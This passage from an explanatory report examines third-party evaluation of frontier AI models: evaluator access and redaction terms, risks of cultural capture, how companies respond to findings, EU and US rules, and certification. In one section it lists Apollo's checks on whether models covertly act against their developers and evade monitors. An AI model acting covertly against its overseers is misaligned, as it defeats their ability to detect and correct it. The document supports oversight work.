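| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
| Access | Company laptops, office space and internal tools, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, checkpoints, training data and monitoring systems, and some staff | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, many transcripts and safety-case documents |
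| What the company can keep out of the report | Narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property, other non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
| What the evaluator can disclose about the limits | Whether it considers the redactions justified | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined, and how the limits affected its conclusions |

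Anthropic's terms are closer to the letter's. They also allow less redaction than the terms for METR's November assessments, which let Anthropic remove any non-public information. It isn't clear how much difference this will make, because details of how a model works are often both the most informative evidence and the most commercially sensitive.

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Probably the most serious restriction is that Transluce will study at least one internal-only model, but the public will see results only for released models. If Apollo is right that some of the gravest risks arise before release, the public report will omit the period when those risks are most likely to appear. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company will at least see them.

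Critics soon pointed to other gaps. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with someone outside an approved list. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise". OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

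Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but agrees that the terms fall short of Altman's promise. He thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The work may well make the models safer, but it gives outsiders less independent evidence.

### Access is only a start

An evaluator can read everything a company has and still be unable to say whether its model is safe. The title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) sums up this problem. Chiodo told Krywko that giving an auditor a million documents has the same effect as giving them none, because auditors mainly need access to people.

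Chiodo expects embedded auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the developer's staff to find it harder to criticise them. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the evaluators or embedding more than one organisation would reduce this risk, but the evaluators would lose some of the inside knowledge that makes embedding useful.

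Access produces better evidence if the evaluator uses it to check a specific claim. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and evaluators try to verify or refute them. At OpenAI, Apollo will examine four claims about *subversion*, meaning covert action by a model against its developer's intentions:

1. Training did not encourage it.
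2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims are much easier to check than "the model is safe". The second can only be as convincing as the tests. Apollo could disprove the third with a single clear example from OpenAI's records, but confirming it would depend on how complete those records are. METR has the similarly specific task of looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.

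Secrecy is less of an obstacle to this kind of work. Apollo Research argues that a third party can make a developer's claim more credible by reviewing its sensitive training records and publishing only the conclusion. This is a sensible compromise, much like the auditing of company accounts. But readers then have to trust the evaluator instead of the developer, so the evaluator's independence and competence matter a great deal.

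The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, says outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it, because internal teams know their systems best. The evidence so far supports this, since an embedded team of six could not match a developer's daily regression tests.

### Do companies act on the findings?

A test before release improves safety only if someone acts on the result. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, November 2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence that companies act on test results. They collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations, which contained 1,120 findings. They classified 211 of these as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible safety hazard under the developers'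 own published frameworks.

Of these findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, that the company had publicly linked to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

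Companies may have acted on some of the findings behind the 86% figure, because a silent repair would have counted as no response. OpenAI's one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent is on record because the company chose to describe it. But even if companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings, the other 77, or 43% of all 179, would still have had no adequate response. Customers also can't confirm a silent repair, so they can't rely on it.

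Some companies want time to fix flaws before findings become public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include such a delay. Security researchers commonly accept one so that attackers don't learn about a flaw first. The Belfer Center's researchers would add formal requirements that companies respond and that someone verify the repair, like those regulators impose in other industries.

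### What the EU requires

The EU comes closest to requiring outside tests of the most capable models. Its AI Act requires developers to evaluate these models and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused.

Signatories commit to having qualified, independent outside evaluators test such models in addition to their own testing. There are two exceptions.

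The first applies when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model whose risks the developer has already found acceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference, apart from small differences, on benchmarks of the relevant dangerous abilities, and it must have no other known change that would make it riskier. The code presumes that a developer knows its own earlier models well enough to use them as references, so in these cases comparing a new model with the developer's earlier ones can replace an outside test.

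This exception makes sense for a minor update, although the comparison won't reveal a blind spot that the two models share. The exception shouldn't apply to a model with clearly greater abilities.

The second exception covers developers that can't find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. They must take the extra uncertainty into account when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A developer can therefore follow the code even if no outsider has tested its model.

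The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers.

Different rules cover "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. For most of the uses on the Act's list, providers can assess their own systems and declare that they comply. The main exception is biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Their providers need an outside assessor, called a *notified body*, unless they have fully applied recognised European standards. AI in products such as medical devices follows the existing rules for those products, which often require a notified body too. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for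 the listed uses.

### American states and Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the models trained with the most computing power, with stricter duties for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework. Before releasing a new model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part, though they may lawfully report that none did. The law forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, so a company must be careful how it describes its internal results.

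New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on changes that brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires an outside evaluator's approval before a release.

At the federal level, companies have made voluntary promises, including a pledge in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Members of Congress want to go further. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how they would do it:

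- The MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models cause.
- The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

None of them had become law by 4 December. For now, campaigners such as the Torchbearer Community can fairly complain that no one in the United States has to halt a model, even after a trustworthy warning from an evaluator.

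### Who may certify what

Several organisations can issue formal statements about an AI system or its developer, but the statements cover different things:

| Who | What they can formally state |
|---|---|
| The provider of a high-risk system | That its own system meets the EU's requirements |
| A notified body | That a particular biometric system or regulated product meets those requirements |
| An accredited auditor using the ISO/IEC 42001 standard | That a company has suitable procedures for managing AI |
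| METR, Apollo Research and similar evaluators | What they found on the questions they examined |
| The US and UK government institutes | What their tests showed |

Of the items on this list, a notified body's certificate comes closest to an independent safety certification. It covers requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight, but only for a system with a defined purpose. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which Anthropic obtained in January 2025, covers how a company manages AI, not how its models behave. The UK institute has said its evaluations do not aim to declare any system safe.

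Nobody currently certifies that a general-purpose language model is safe. A certifier would first need a standard to test against, and Krywko found that there is no agreed standard even for what a rigorous audit involves. Some evaluators have begun to use AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, but it covers the conditions under which they work and does not specify how safely a model must behave to pass.
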